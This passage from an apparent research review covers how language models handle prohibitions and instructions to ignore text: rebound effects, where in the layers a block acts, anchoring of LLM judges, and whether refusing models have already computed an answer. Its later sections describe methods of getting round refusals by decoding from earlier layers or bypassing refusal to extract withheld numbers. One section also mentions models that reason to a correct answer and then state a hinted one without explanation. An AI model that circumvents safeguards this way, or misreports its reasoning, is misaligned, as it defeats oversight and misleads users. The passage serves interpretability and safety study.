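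To look for subtler traces, they scored how close each output was in meaning to the concept. Outputs under a direct prohibition were 0.012 closer than matched outputs with no mention of the concept, a tenth of the effect of requesting it (0.120). The indirect prohibition produced the same shift. The shift is easy to recognise in some examples, such as when models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care.

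When the prompt forbade something unrelated, the outputs averaged 0.299 on the same measure, higher than the 0.284 for outputs that had to avoid the concept itself. In other words, a description of the Arctic came slightly closer to white bears after a ban on flowers than after a ban on white bears. Part of the reason must be that 12 percent of the outputs under the unrelated ban named the concept outright. Still, if any prohibition moves the text in this direction, the shift of 0.012 can't count as evidence that the forbidden concept leaked into the answer.

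### Rebound after a prohibition

A prohibition could also backfire, making the forbidden word more likely than it would otherwise have been. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested for this in nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of their 5,000 prompts gave a topic, told the model not to mention a word such as "sheep", and then added up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The filler was on-topic text, bland grammatical text or repetition. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word $X$ as the next word. With $\ell$ for the length of the filler, expressed as a percentile from 0 to 1, their measure of rebound is

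$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) \;-\; \underset{\ell' \ge 0.95}{\mathrm{average}}\; \log_2 p(X \mid \ell')$$

A positive value means that the word is more likely at that point than after the longest filler. Most models showed a strong rebound straight after the prohibition. Rebound was generally largest with on-topic filler and smallest with repetition. In the detailed results, rebound mostly weakened as the filler got longer, contrary to the abstract's claim that it intensifies. In eight of the nine models, rebound had dropped to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of filler lengths, whatever the type of filler, and in more than half of those cases within the first tenth.

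The same pattern would be expected even if the prohibition had no special effect. Language models tend to assign a higher probability to a word that has just appeared, and the influence of one mention should fade as more text follows. A prompt saying "Do mention sheep" might give a similar curve. Mann and colleagues also compared their prompts with neutral ones that left out the prohibition, but those also left out the word "sheep", so neither comparison can show whether the prohibition backfired or the word was just mentioned recently. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, were not trained to follow instructions, so there was little reason to expect them to obey. GPT-OSS-20B, which had that training, showed almost no rebound and sometimes the reverse.

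Mann and colleagues also tested how attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct affect the likelihood of the forbidden word. Each attention step consists of many heads, parallel units that each weight earlier tokens differently. The researchers disabled the model's heads, more than a thousand in all, to measure the effect of each. Most made almost no difference, while fifteen to twenty accounted for at least 80 percent of the rebound. On average, heads in layers 0 to 7 made the forbidden word less likely. The strongest individual suppressors were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17. From layer 20 on, the effects were generally smaller.

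The experiment shows which heads the outcome depends on, but not where the model lowers the word's score. Disabling a head in layer 3 changes the input to every later layer. If that head helps the model combine "do", "not" and "mention" into a prohibition, disabling it will make the forbidden word more likely even if the model applies the prohibition in layer 25. The result is therefore compatible with late suppression, although it seems to place the block in the early layers and its partial failure in the middle ones. A head that lowers the score of "sheep" might also do the same to any word that has just appeared, forbidden or not.

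### Forbidding a one-word answer

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, ran a test that comes closer to locating the block. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers, had to answer in one word while avoiding a particular word, for example by naming the capital of France without using "Paris". The 2,500 prompts also included idioms, common-sense questions and some surreal sentences.

Each prompt first ran without the prohibition, to measure $P_0$, the probability that the model would give the word anyway. Over 40,000 sampled answers, the chance of breaking the rule rose with it:

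$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

The model used the forbidden word in 5 percent of answers when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44 percent when it was 0.8 or more. Individual prompts varied widely, but on average, prohibitions failed most often when the model would most likely have said the word without them, which is also when someone would have the most reason to use them.

Rana then compared prompts on which the model's most likely answer contained the word (failures) with those on which it didn't (successes). Among words with $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered the probability by 0.90 in successes and by only 0.19 in failures. Some of this difference comes from how failures are defined, since a word has to stay fairly likely to be the top answer. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27 percent of failures, compared with 13 percent of successes. Naming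 a word can therefore prime it, but in most failures the prohibition lowered the word's probability too little.

Attending more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" does not explain the model's failures, because it happened in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes. Ramnauth and Scassellati reported that a few attention heads in Llama attended more to a concept when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt requested it. The similar rates in failures and successes are a reason not to read much into such patterns until someone has linked them to what the model writes.

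To find where the model blocks a forbidden word, Rana applied the logit lens at every layer. Up to layer 21, the word had almost no probability, whether or not it was forbidden. Over layers 22 to 27, its probability rose steeply if there was no prohibition. When the prohibition failed, the probability also kept rising, but when it worked, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. In those layers, the feed-forward steps pushed towards the forbidden word and attention pushed weakly against it. For the words the model was most likely to say, the last feed-forward step pushed harder when the prohibition failed than when it worked.

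Activation patching confirmed that the upper layers matter. Rana took hidden states from a run without the prohibition and inserted them into the run with it. Where the model had successfully avoided the forbidden word, doing this in layers 20 to 27 raised the word's probability by as much as 0.38. Doing it in the early layers made no difference, since the layers above could still apply the prohibition. Replacing the state after the last layer necessarily restores the answer from the run without the prohibition, so the result is informative mainly for showing where the effect begins. In this model and on this task, the prohibition affects the answer in roughly the top 30 percent of layers.

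That supports late suppression in one respect, but it doesn't show that the model had the forbidden answer ready and then blocked it. Even without a prohibition, the logit lens found no sign of the word before layer 22. The word may have been there in a form that the logit lens can't read. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example from a prompt asking a model to think of a sport without naming it. One model wrote about a boot connecting with a sphere, avoiding even the word "ball". At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a score of 0.54, while the logit lens found only fragments of punctuation, at about 0.001. This is a single example, and the prompt told the model to have the sport in mind, but a researcher using only the logit lens would have missed the sport.

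### Being told not to think about something

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Claude models that Anthropic's Jack Lindsey first published in 2025, tests whether a model can keep a concept out of its hidden states when the concept has no bearing on the output. The model is told to copy a sentence while thinking about, or not thinking about, an unrelated word such as "aquariums", so the correct output is the same either way.

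To measure how strongly the model represented "aquariums", Lindsey recorded its hidden state just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then compared the resulting direction with the hidden states over the copied sentence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most models, the word was still represented more strongly than unrelated words after a "don't think" instruction. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Phrases that only put the word in a positive or negative sentence, such as "There is no such thing as aquariums", had much weaker effects, so the models were responding to more than a nearby "no" or "don't".

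The difference between the "think" and "don't think" instructions usually appeared in the upper half of the layers and shrank towards the end. At the final layer, the word's representation was still above the baseline in older models, such as the Claude 3 family, but had returned to it in newer ones, such as Opus 4.1. A newer model could therefore represent a word in its middle and upper layers without becoming more likely to output it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses only a few prompt wordings, and its concept directions may represent meanings other than the intended one.

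*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats the copying task with the J-lens and more kinds of instruction. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" and concentrated on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the J-lens list at several layers in the middle of the word "crookedly". With no instruction, the target concept almost never reached the top of the list. It did so more often when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task, which the paper classes as an "ignore" instruction, and much more often still when the prompt told the model to think about it.

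The paper compares this with the white bear effect in people, since telling the model to ignore a concept makes it appear more often than giving no instruction does. An appendix adds a more useful baseline, in which the prompt names the concept but gives no instruction about it. For both concepts and sums to be worked out silently, a bare mention was enough to bring the target to the top of the list on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only a little. Telling the model "Whatever you do, do not think about" the concept gave about the same rate as the bare mention, while telling it to "ignore" the concept gave a clearly lower one.

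On these tasks, telling the models that a concept was irrelevant reduced its presence below the level that mentioning it would have caused. Forbidding them to think about the concept left it at about that level, so the prohibition neither helped nor backfired. A fair test for rebound would have to compare against the effect of mentioning the concept alone, and most of the experiments described so far lack that baseline.

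A further test compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model on 40 concepts (30 famous names and 10 common nouns). Both models copied every sentence perfectly. Under these prompts, the concept reached the top five words of the J-lens list somewhere in the sentence on nearly every trial, whether the models were told to think about it or told not to. When they were told not to, words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five on 93 percent of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and 17 percent in the base model. "Damn" did so on 82 percent of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and 30 percent in the base model. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared when the models were told to think about the concept.

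*Verbalizable Representations* tentatively suggests that the post-trained model noticed its own failure, but acknowledges that the instruction alone might have brought up these words. A text that says "don't think about the Golden Gate Bridge" often goes on to joke about failing. Comparing failed trials with successful ones would help separate the two explanations, but almost every trial failed. Post-training clearly changed how the model represented the situation, but it did not visibly help keep the concept out.

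### Open models, old and new

A 2026 benchmark, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, ran the copying task on 25 models with public weights, from 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. It expresses each effect relative to the model's own random variation, which makes models of different sizes roughly comparable. Nearly all the models represented a concept more strongly when told to think about it. Most could adjust the strength on a scale from 1 to 4, and many could confine the concept to part of the sentence. None could confine it to a particular layer. The effects, like Lindsey's, appeared mainly in the upper half of the model's layers, and they mostly persisted when the researchers replaced copying with a harder algebra task.

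"Don't think" brought the concept down to about the level it had with no instruction, and almost never below. This seems to conflict with the J-lens results, in which the concept stayed well above that level, but differences between the measures could explain it. The J-lens test counted a trial if the concept topped the list at any single layer and token, and Lindsey found that these representations often come in brief spikes. The benchmark averaged over the sentence and, for each model, used the layer where suppression worked best, so it could easily miss an occasional spike or a concept that persisted in other layers.

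The benchmark also combines its six measures into an overall score for control. In five of the seven model families, the newest model scored lowest. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models in the set, scored highest at 0.54 out of 1, and the two GPT-OSS models scored lowest. The models differed mainly in how well they could raise a concept, adjust its level and control its timing. They barely differed on the "don't think" measure, so the overall scores don't show that newer models are worse at keeping forbidden concepts out. Lindsey's results look partly similar, since the older Claude models typically had the larger gap between "think" and "don't think".

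This kind of control seems to need no special training. In two versions of Olmo, an open model whose developers release copies from different stages of training, the overall score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.38 by the end of base-model training, then changed little during post-training.

One reader of *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* objected that a model told not to think about bread still has to store the information that it should avoid bread. It might store this separately from its usual representation of bread, in a form the benchmark's measure would not detect. A return to the baseline would then show only that the usual representation had gone.

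### Withholding a word depends on representing it

An experiment in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations* tests whether a model uses that ordinary representation to avoid saying a word. Each prompt implied something without naming it. One described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. The researchers kept the 63 items on which the model reliably did both. They then deleted the J-lens direction for the implied answer, "France" in this example, from one of two bands of layers.

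Deleting the direction for France in layers between 75 and 92 percent of the way up the model made it less likely to say "France", whether it had to name the country or a different one. That fits other evidence that the directions in these layers prepare the next word. Deleting it between 38 and 54 percent of the way up had hardly any effect when the model had to name the country, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake when it had to name a different one. Deleting the direction for another country by the same amount had a much smaller effect.

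This result provides the causal evidence that the probing studies lack. The model's representation of "France" in the middle layers helps it avoid saying "France", much as Ramnauth and Scassellati had suspected of forbidden concepts in general. The model didn't need that representation to give the answer, presumably because it could reach the answer another way. The fivefold increase is from a low base, since the researchers had chosen items on which the model seldom said the forbidden word. The task also differs slightly from an ordinary prohibition, because the prompt doesn't name the word to avoid and the model has to infer it.

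A probe that finds a forbidden concept in a model's middle layers may therefore be detecting part of the mechanism that keeps the model from mentioning it. A developer who deletes the concept there could make the model more likely to mention it.

### How late is the block?

The experiments place the effects of a prohibition at very different depths:

| What the experiment found | Model | Position in the stack |
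|---|---|---|
| Heads that on average make a forbidden word less likely (Mann and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Bottom quarter |
| Strongest heads that make it more likely (Mann and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | About 40 to 55 percent |
| Representation needed to avoid an implied word (*Verbalizable Representations*) | Claude | 38 to 54 percent |
| "Think" and "don't think" move apart (*Emergent Introspective Awareness*) | Claude models | Mostly the upper half |
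| Prohibition changes a one-word answer (Rana) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | About the top 30 percent |

These can all be true of the same model. To obey a prohibition, a model has to identify what the instruction forbids, keep that information available, and lower the forbidden word's score when it would otherwise come up. Disabling heads can disrupt any of these steps. Rana's patching isolates the last step because it replaces only the state from which the model answers and leaves the rest of the prompt in place. Deleting "France" disrupts something in between.

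The claim that the block arises late is therefore about right for the last step, at least for one-word answers in a 7-billion-parameter model, but wrong for the whole safeguard, because that last step depends on a representation from the middle layers. Longer texts might work differently. A model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives would have many chances to avoid them long before "knife" was a likely next word, for example by describing the curtains. None of these studies has used patching to follow a prohibition through a longer text.

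The claim that early processing stays the same has been tested less. In Llama, the probes gave almost identical scores for forbidden and requested concepts up to layer 4, and slightly lower scores for forbidden concepts from layer 8, a quarter of the way through the model. That difference is small, but it appears well before the layers where a prohibition changed Qwen's answers. The J-lens can't help test the claim in layers that early.

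## Does text a model is told to ignore still sway its answers?

Since a model that ignores a passage should answer as it would have without it, researchers can measure failure from outputs alone. Let $\bar y_{\text{ignored}}$ be a model's average answer when the prompt contains the text and an instruction to ignore it, and $\bar y_{\text{absent}}$ its average answer when the prompt leaves the text out. The ignored-minus-absent measure is

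$$D = \bar y_{\text{ignored}} - \bar y_{\text{absent}}$$

When the model chooses between options, $y$ is the share of runs in which it picks a given option. If $D$ reliably differs from zero and nothing else differed between the prompts, the text affected the output. A value of zero is less informative, because the model may have processed the text in full and then disregarded it, or shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

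### A grader that sees an earlier score

Developers often use one language model to grade another's work, and the prompt for grading a revised draft may include the previous draft's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the old score affects the new one. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 graded a single summary from 0 to 5, either on its own or with a note that called it a second attempt and gave an earlier score. The researchers made up the earlier scores (1, 2, 3 or 3.9), so the scores contained no information about the summary's quality. The prompt was either plain, asked for step-by-step analysis, or told the model to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

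| Prompt | Average grade without the note | Average grade with the note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| "Disregard" warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

With the warning, $D$ is 4.04 − 4.50 = −0.46, so the warning didn't reduce the effect. Both prompts need to contain the warning to isolate the effect of the note, because the warning raised the grade from 4.25 to 4.50 even when there was no note. Comparing 4.04 with the plain prompt's 4.25 would give a drop of only about 0.2, which would wrongly suggest that the warning had halved the effect.

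The warning changed how the model used the score. Under the plain prompt, each extra point in the made-up score raised the grade by about 0.27. Under the warning, the size of the score made almost no difference, but the grade was still lower whenever the note was there. Perhaps learning that a draft had failed once was enough to lower the grade. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the note.

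This test of the warning covers only one text and one model. The main experiment had no warning and covered eight models and 20 texts. Seven models gave grades 0.03 to 0.71 points lower on average when they saw an earlier score, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. Claude-4.5-Sonnet shifted the most, passing 22 percentage points fewer answers. All the made-up scores were below the pass mark of 4, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would have raised the grades.

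The warning worked better on a company's data, where GPT-4.1 sorted messages into three compliance categories. On 219 messages, showing the model a wrong label without the warning lowered its accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4 percent whether or not it saw the label. Even with the warning, the model switched to the wrong label on 7 of the 163 messages it had classified correctly without seeing the label, so changes on other messages must have offset these errors. The warning helped less on another 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong. Seeing that classifier's label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 21.6 to 11.3 percent without the warning, and from 29.7 to 22.5 percent with it.

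### Known outcomes and stray numbers

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested an explicit instruction to disregard a known outcome on more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models read 90 short everyday situations and estimated how likely an outcome was. In another version, Jhang told the models that the outcome had happened, instructed them to set this aside, and asked what they would have predicted from the situation alone. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

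These models erred slightly in the other direction, giving lower estimates after learning the outcome than they gave originally. Based on the study's confidence bounds, the drop was at least 1.2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Sonnet 5.5, and, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.3 with little reasoning and 2.4 with more. When Jhang removed the instruction to set the outcome aside but kept the rest of the question, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 points. The instruction therefore had an effect, and the models may have overcorrected, which would mean they used the outcome rather than ignoring it. But the original question was worded differently, which could also explain the lower estimates, and Jhang doesn't identify a cause.

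Stray numbers can also pull estimates towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models 40 questions, such as how much a pelican weighs, 100 times each with and without an irrelevant sentence like "The slot machine stopped on 114." They counted an answer as swayed if the difference was statistically reliable and averaged more than 20 percent of the original answer. The number swayed answers to 61 and 68 percent of questions in the two smallest models (0.5 and 1 billion parameters), 13 percent in GPT-4o and 5 percent in Qwen3-235B with reasoning switched on.

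That comparison included no instruction to ignore the number. Huang and colleagues separately tried several remedies for anchoring, and none removed it completely. According to Jhang, earlier work by Lou and Sun found that anchoring in stronger GPT models persisted despite instructions to ignore the anchor. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested nearly the opposite instruction, telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell slightly on all five questions, but the change was too small to be statistically reliable, and longer reasoning made no difference.

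### Passages without any bearing on the answer

A paragraph can sway a model more than a stray number does, perhaps because it looks more like information. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave models 24 workplace decisions, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about half the time without any extra text, but only 0.5 percent of the time after reading an account of failure. Claude Opus 4.7 shifted by about 40 percentage points in either direction, depending on whether the account described failure or success.

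In the researchers' shopping tasks, the reviews are irrelevant to the choice, whereas a story about failures could be a fair reason to be careful. The user asks for the cheapest product that meets a list of requirements, and the reviews cover only other things, such as packaging. In five open models, these reviews more than doubled the probability of choosing the wrong product. Criticising the wrong product raised its chances of being chosen almost as much as praising it (17 points against 19), so the models seem to have responded more to the mention of the product than to the praise or criticism.

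Zheng and colleagues also tested reminders on the open models, though none told the models outright to ignore the passage. A reminder to think critically reduced the effect of negative accounts by about 37 percent but didn't reduce the effect of positive ones. A reminder to be objective narrowed the gap between opposing opinions by 15 to 20 percent. Even with no passage, the reminder to think critically lowered the share of less cautious choices from about 43 to 34 percent, so part of the apparent improvement came from a shift in the baseline, as in the grading example.

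More specific warnings may do better. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to check whether answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. Given only the texts of both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, Gemini caught only one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches in these three, but few in the smaller Gemma 4 26B. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid.

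### How irrelevant text lowers support for an answer

Text can affect an answer without suggesting a different one. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues put sentences such as "Computers are useful" before prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". In this example, the added sentence lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1 on a logarithmic scale. They studied five open base models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

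The hidden states at the subject of the question ("Germany" in this example) still held the associated facts, and attention heads that retrieve answers from the surrounding text mostly did not attend to the irrelevant sentence. A small group of other heads caused part of the damage by shifting some of their attention from the question to that sentence. These heads then added more support for words related to the sentence and less for the right answer. Support for "Berlin" fell mainly because the heads drew less from the question, rather than because the sentence counted against it.

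Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten attention heads per model from attending to the irrelevant text, which recovered an average of 57 percent of the lost accuracy across four tasks. This suggests one way a model could represent everything it needs for the right answer and still be swayed. The researchers didn't test whether an instruction to ignore the text prevents the heads from shifting attention to it.

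### Stroop-type tests

In the classic Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Text-only models can't see ink, so in *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models a word and a separate colour label, and told them to name the label and ignore the word. The researchers compared the results with published data from people.

| | Word and colour agree | Word and colour conflict | Drop |
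|---|---|---|---|
| Models | .926 | .555 | .371 |
| People | .976 | .925 | .051 |

On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word itself 38 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters had much less trouble. Their accuracy dropped by an average of only .043 more than people's, with an interval that includes zero, and only three of them had a larger drop than people.

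The averages may mix failures to understand the task with failures caused by distraction. A model that misunderstood the task and always read out the word would score perfectly when the word and colour agree and zero when they conflict. The comparison with people is also loose, because people saw real ink and answered under time pressure, while the models did neither.

A Stroop score isn't quite an ignored-minus-absent measure either, since a matching word can help as well as a conflicting one hurt. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used a neutral word as the baseline instead. A prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer, or target, is "forest", and "hospital" is the distractor from the word's usual meaning. In the neutral version, a bland word such as "class" takes the place of "doctor". With $S$ for the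 model's preference for the target, interference is the preference that the familiar word costs:

$$S = \log P(\text{target}) - \log P(\text{distractor}), \qquad \Delta = \bar S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{conflict}}$$

Interference was positive on average in all 11 models, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. It varied with the kind of redefinition:

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Interference | Odds of target over distractor fall by a factor of about |
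|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | 3.97 | 53 |
| Another sense or a name | "jaguar" means "car" | 2.66 | 14 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | 2.54 | 13 |
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | 1.16 | 3 |

Opposites may show less interference partly because the task in those prompts was to give a synonym rather than a related word. Even strong interference does not always change the answer. In the "doctor" example, one model's odds still favored "forest" over "hospital" by about 3,000 to 1, down from about 17 million to 1 in the neutral version.

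The "preserved targets" in Wang's title come from a patching experiment on opposites in five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Wang copied hidden states from the neutral run into the conflict run at three places: the redefined word, the target in the definition, and the redefined word in the question. This restored nearly all of the lost preference for the target. Wang then replaced only the state at the target with one from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and in every model the average preference for the target was weaker than with no patch.

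Both patches lowered the distractor's score, but the failed one also sharply reduced the target's score, which the successful one mostly preserved. The model therefore had to keep the new meaning available as well as suppress the old one. The states from other items usually came from different target words, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model needs the link between the word and its new meaning or just the identity of the target.

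### Text that models disregard anyway

Models sometimes disregard text that they should use. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told models to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The models should have accepted answers that matched the replacement, but they often relied on their own knowledge instead. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. The problem nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the model's prior beliefs. This shows that a text's influence depends partly on whether it conflicts with those beliefs. It isn't evidence that models can ignore text on request, since they were instructed to use the reference.

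*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that completely irrelevant information hardly changed the accuracy of most models that judged whether requests and responses were safe. This measures overall accuracy, so individual verdicts could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

### From small models to current ones

When the text is plainly irrelevant to the answer, larger models are mostly better at ignoring it. This held for slot-machine numbers and colour words, and Wang found less interference in larger and instruction-tuned models. Jhang also tested numbers that the prompt described as output from a random number generator. On a scale where 1 means that estimates moved in full proportion to the numbers, Qwen3-8B scored 0.95, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 showed only small effects. But GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers, so the numbers had less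 chance to sway it.

Text that looks like information doesn't show the same trend. Among the models that saw earlier scores, a 3-billion-parameter Llama had one of the largest shifts relative to the normal spread of grades, but GPT-4.1's shift was almost as large, and grades from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llamas barely changed. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of workplace decisions, all three closed models shifted more on average than any of the five open ones. The researchers had switched off the closed models' reasoning, but reasoning may not have helped, since switching it on in Qwen3-32B made the effect of positive accounts 24 points larger.

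Results on small models therefore don't reliably predict the size of the effect in current ones, and can overstate or understate it. Jhang's study gives the most direct evidence on recent models explicitly told to disregard something, and the shifts that remained after the instruction were small. But it covers only known outcomes in everyday situations. None of these experiments tested whether models that recent can disregard an earlier score or a persuasive passage when told to.

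## When a model refuses, has it already worked out the answer?

Researchers can tell from outputs alone when an irrelevant passage has changed an answer. Refusals give them much less to compare, because "I can't help with that" reads the same whether or not the model had worked out an answer. The evidence has to come from hidden states, or from what the model writes once it has been made to stop refusing.

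A model trained to refuse all questions about knives must at least recognise the topic. It may also have stored relevant facts during training, such as that kitchen knives are mostly made of steel. Other answers have to be worked out. To name the capital of the country where Victorinox makes its knives, a model has to identify the country as Switzerland before it can identify the capital as Bern. A plan for sharpening six different knives within an hour takes many more steps. Finding that a refusing model has recognised the topic, stored a relevant fact or worked out an answer doesn't show that it has done the other two.

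Recalling facts and working out answers also seem to depend on different processing, since removing most of the J-space hurt Claude's unspoken reasoning but not its recall of facts. A safeguard could therefore prevent longer reasoning without affecting recall.

### What can exist before the first word

A model assigns a probability to an answer of $n$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_n$, one token at a time. With $x$ for the prompt,

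$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The model computes each factor in its own forward pass, so when it has read the request but written nothing, it has computed only the first. The sixth step of the sharpening plan depends on the wording of the first five, which the model hasn't written yet. If the model then starts with "Sorry", it has not produced a finished plan that it could be hiding.

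A model that refuses might still have an outline of the answer. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict features of the response a model went on to write from its hidden states on the prompt. These features included the response's length, the number of steps in a maths solution, which of four animals a story would feature, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The probes did better than chance on all of them. The choice of animal or option was easiest to decode from the upper layers, and the length and number of steps from the middle layers.

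This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because a prompt that mentions a farm makes a pig more likely, and a probe could predict the animal from the prompt even if the model hadn't chosen one. The probes also worked, though less well, on datasets they weren't trained on, which rules out quirks of a single dataset but not general cues like the farm. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) guards against such cues by comparing every probe with a baseline that uses only the text of the question. Dong and colleagues also didn't test refusals, and the hidden states before a refusal might predict only a short apology.

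Models that reason in writing before they reply are an exception, because they generate text before the first word of the reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives examples from open reasoning models that received multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint. Some reasoned their way to the correct option, often over hundreds of tokens, and then replied with the letter from the hint and no explanation. These models followed a hint rather than refusing, but a model could presumably also draft an answer in its reasoning and then decline to give it. The answer would then exist before the refusal, and anyone with access to the reasoning could read it without a probe.

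### Decoding refused content from earlier layers

The claim that harmful content sits in earlier layers while safeguards act in later ones comes from *Who's asking?*, by Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), which is mostly about how a model's impression of the user affects what it refuses. To find out where refusal arises, the researchers gave Llama 2 13B Chat, which has 40 layers, 100 requests reworded to seem less blatantly harmful. For the first token of the response, they sent the hidden state from an earlier layer directly to the output step, skipping the layers in between. The full model then wrote the rest. Another language model judged whether each response started to answer the request or showed willingness to do so.

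| How the model produced its first token | Share of requests counted as answered |
|---|---|
| All layers, as usual | 0.39 |
| The best single earlier layer | 0.40 |
| Any of the layers tried in the upper two-thirds of the stack | 0.55 |

The best single layer added one request in a hundred, and it was more than halfway up the stack, so it was hardly early. The 0.55 counts a request as answered if skipping ahead from any of the layers worked. The researchers tried every other layer, which gave each request 13 chances. Of the 61 requests that the model normally didn't answer, 16 more would then count as answered. If the layers had independent chances of success, a chance of $q$ at each one would produce that result when

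$$1 - (1 - q)^{13} = \tfrac{16}{61}$$

which gives a $q$ of about 2 percent. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that different layers guard against different requests. That may be true, but small random changes to the first token could produce the same figure. A fairer baseline would also give the unmodified model 13 tries, with some randomness in its choice of words.

The score also measures willingness to answer rather than the content of the answer, so a response that began "Sure, here's how" and continued with nonsense could count as a success. To check the automated judge, the researchers asked people to rate responses and excluded those that people found uninformative. Agreement among the human raters was 0.415 on Krippendorff's $\alpha$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With the automated judge included, it was 0.378.

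Only the first token came from the earlier layer, so even with perfect ratings, a success would not show that the harmful content came from there. If that token is "To" instead of "I", the full model may then compute an answer it would not otherwise have started. The experiment is better evidence that refusals depend on how a response begins than that the model had already worked out an answer.

An appendix reports tests on truly early layers, the first to the fifth, in Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B. The tests use only requests that the models normally refuse, 169 for one model and 157 for the other. Skipping ahead from these layers produced more harmful responses, especially in Vicuna, but also more uninformative ones. Raters agreed less here ($\alpha$ = 0.324), and their instructions were to count a response as harmful if it seemed very likely to continue with harmful information. The output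 step is also poorly suited to reading states from such early layers, so the first token was probably close to arbitrary.

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026), a more recent paper, presents a causal analysis suggesting that early layers detect that a prompt is harmful, late layers generate the response along with a signal of harmfulness, and a few neurons in the final layer act as a gate based on that signal. This supports a late block on output, but unlike the earlier work, it places the response in the late layers too. Since each forward pass produces one token, such a gate would hold back the next token rather than a whole answer.

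### Stored associations survive training

Shrivastava and Holtzman looked for specific refused information. They asked the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B for numbers such as the average IQ in a country or the divorce rate in an occupation. They used two methods of bypassing refusal and recorded the numbers that the models then gave. Separately, they had the models read a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, and saved the hidden state at the last token. With these states as the rows of a matrix $A$ and the recorded numbers as $y$, the probe's weights are

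$$\hat w = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top y$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the weights small to limit overfitting.

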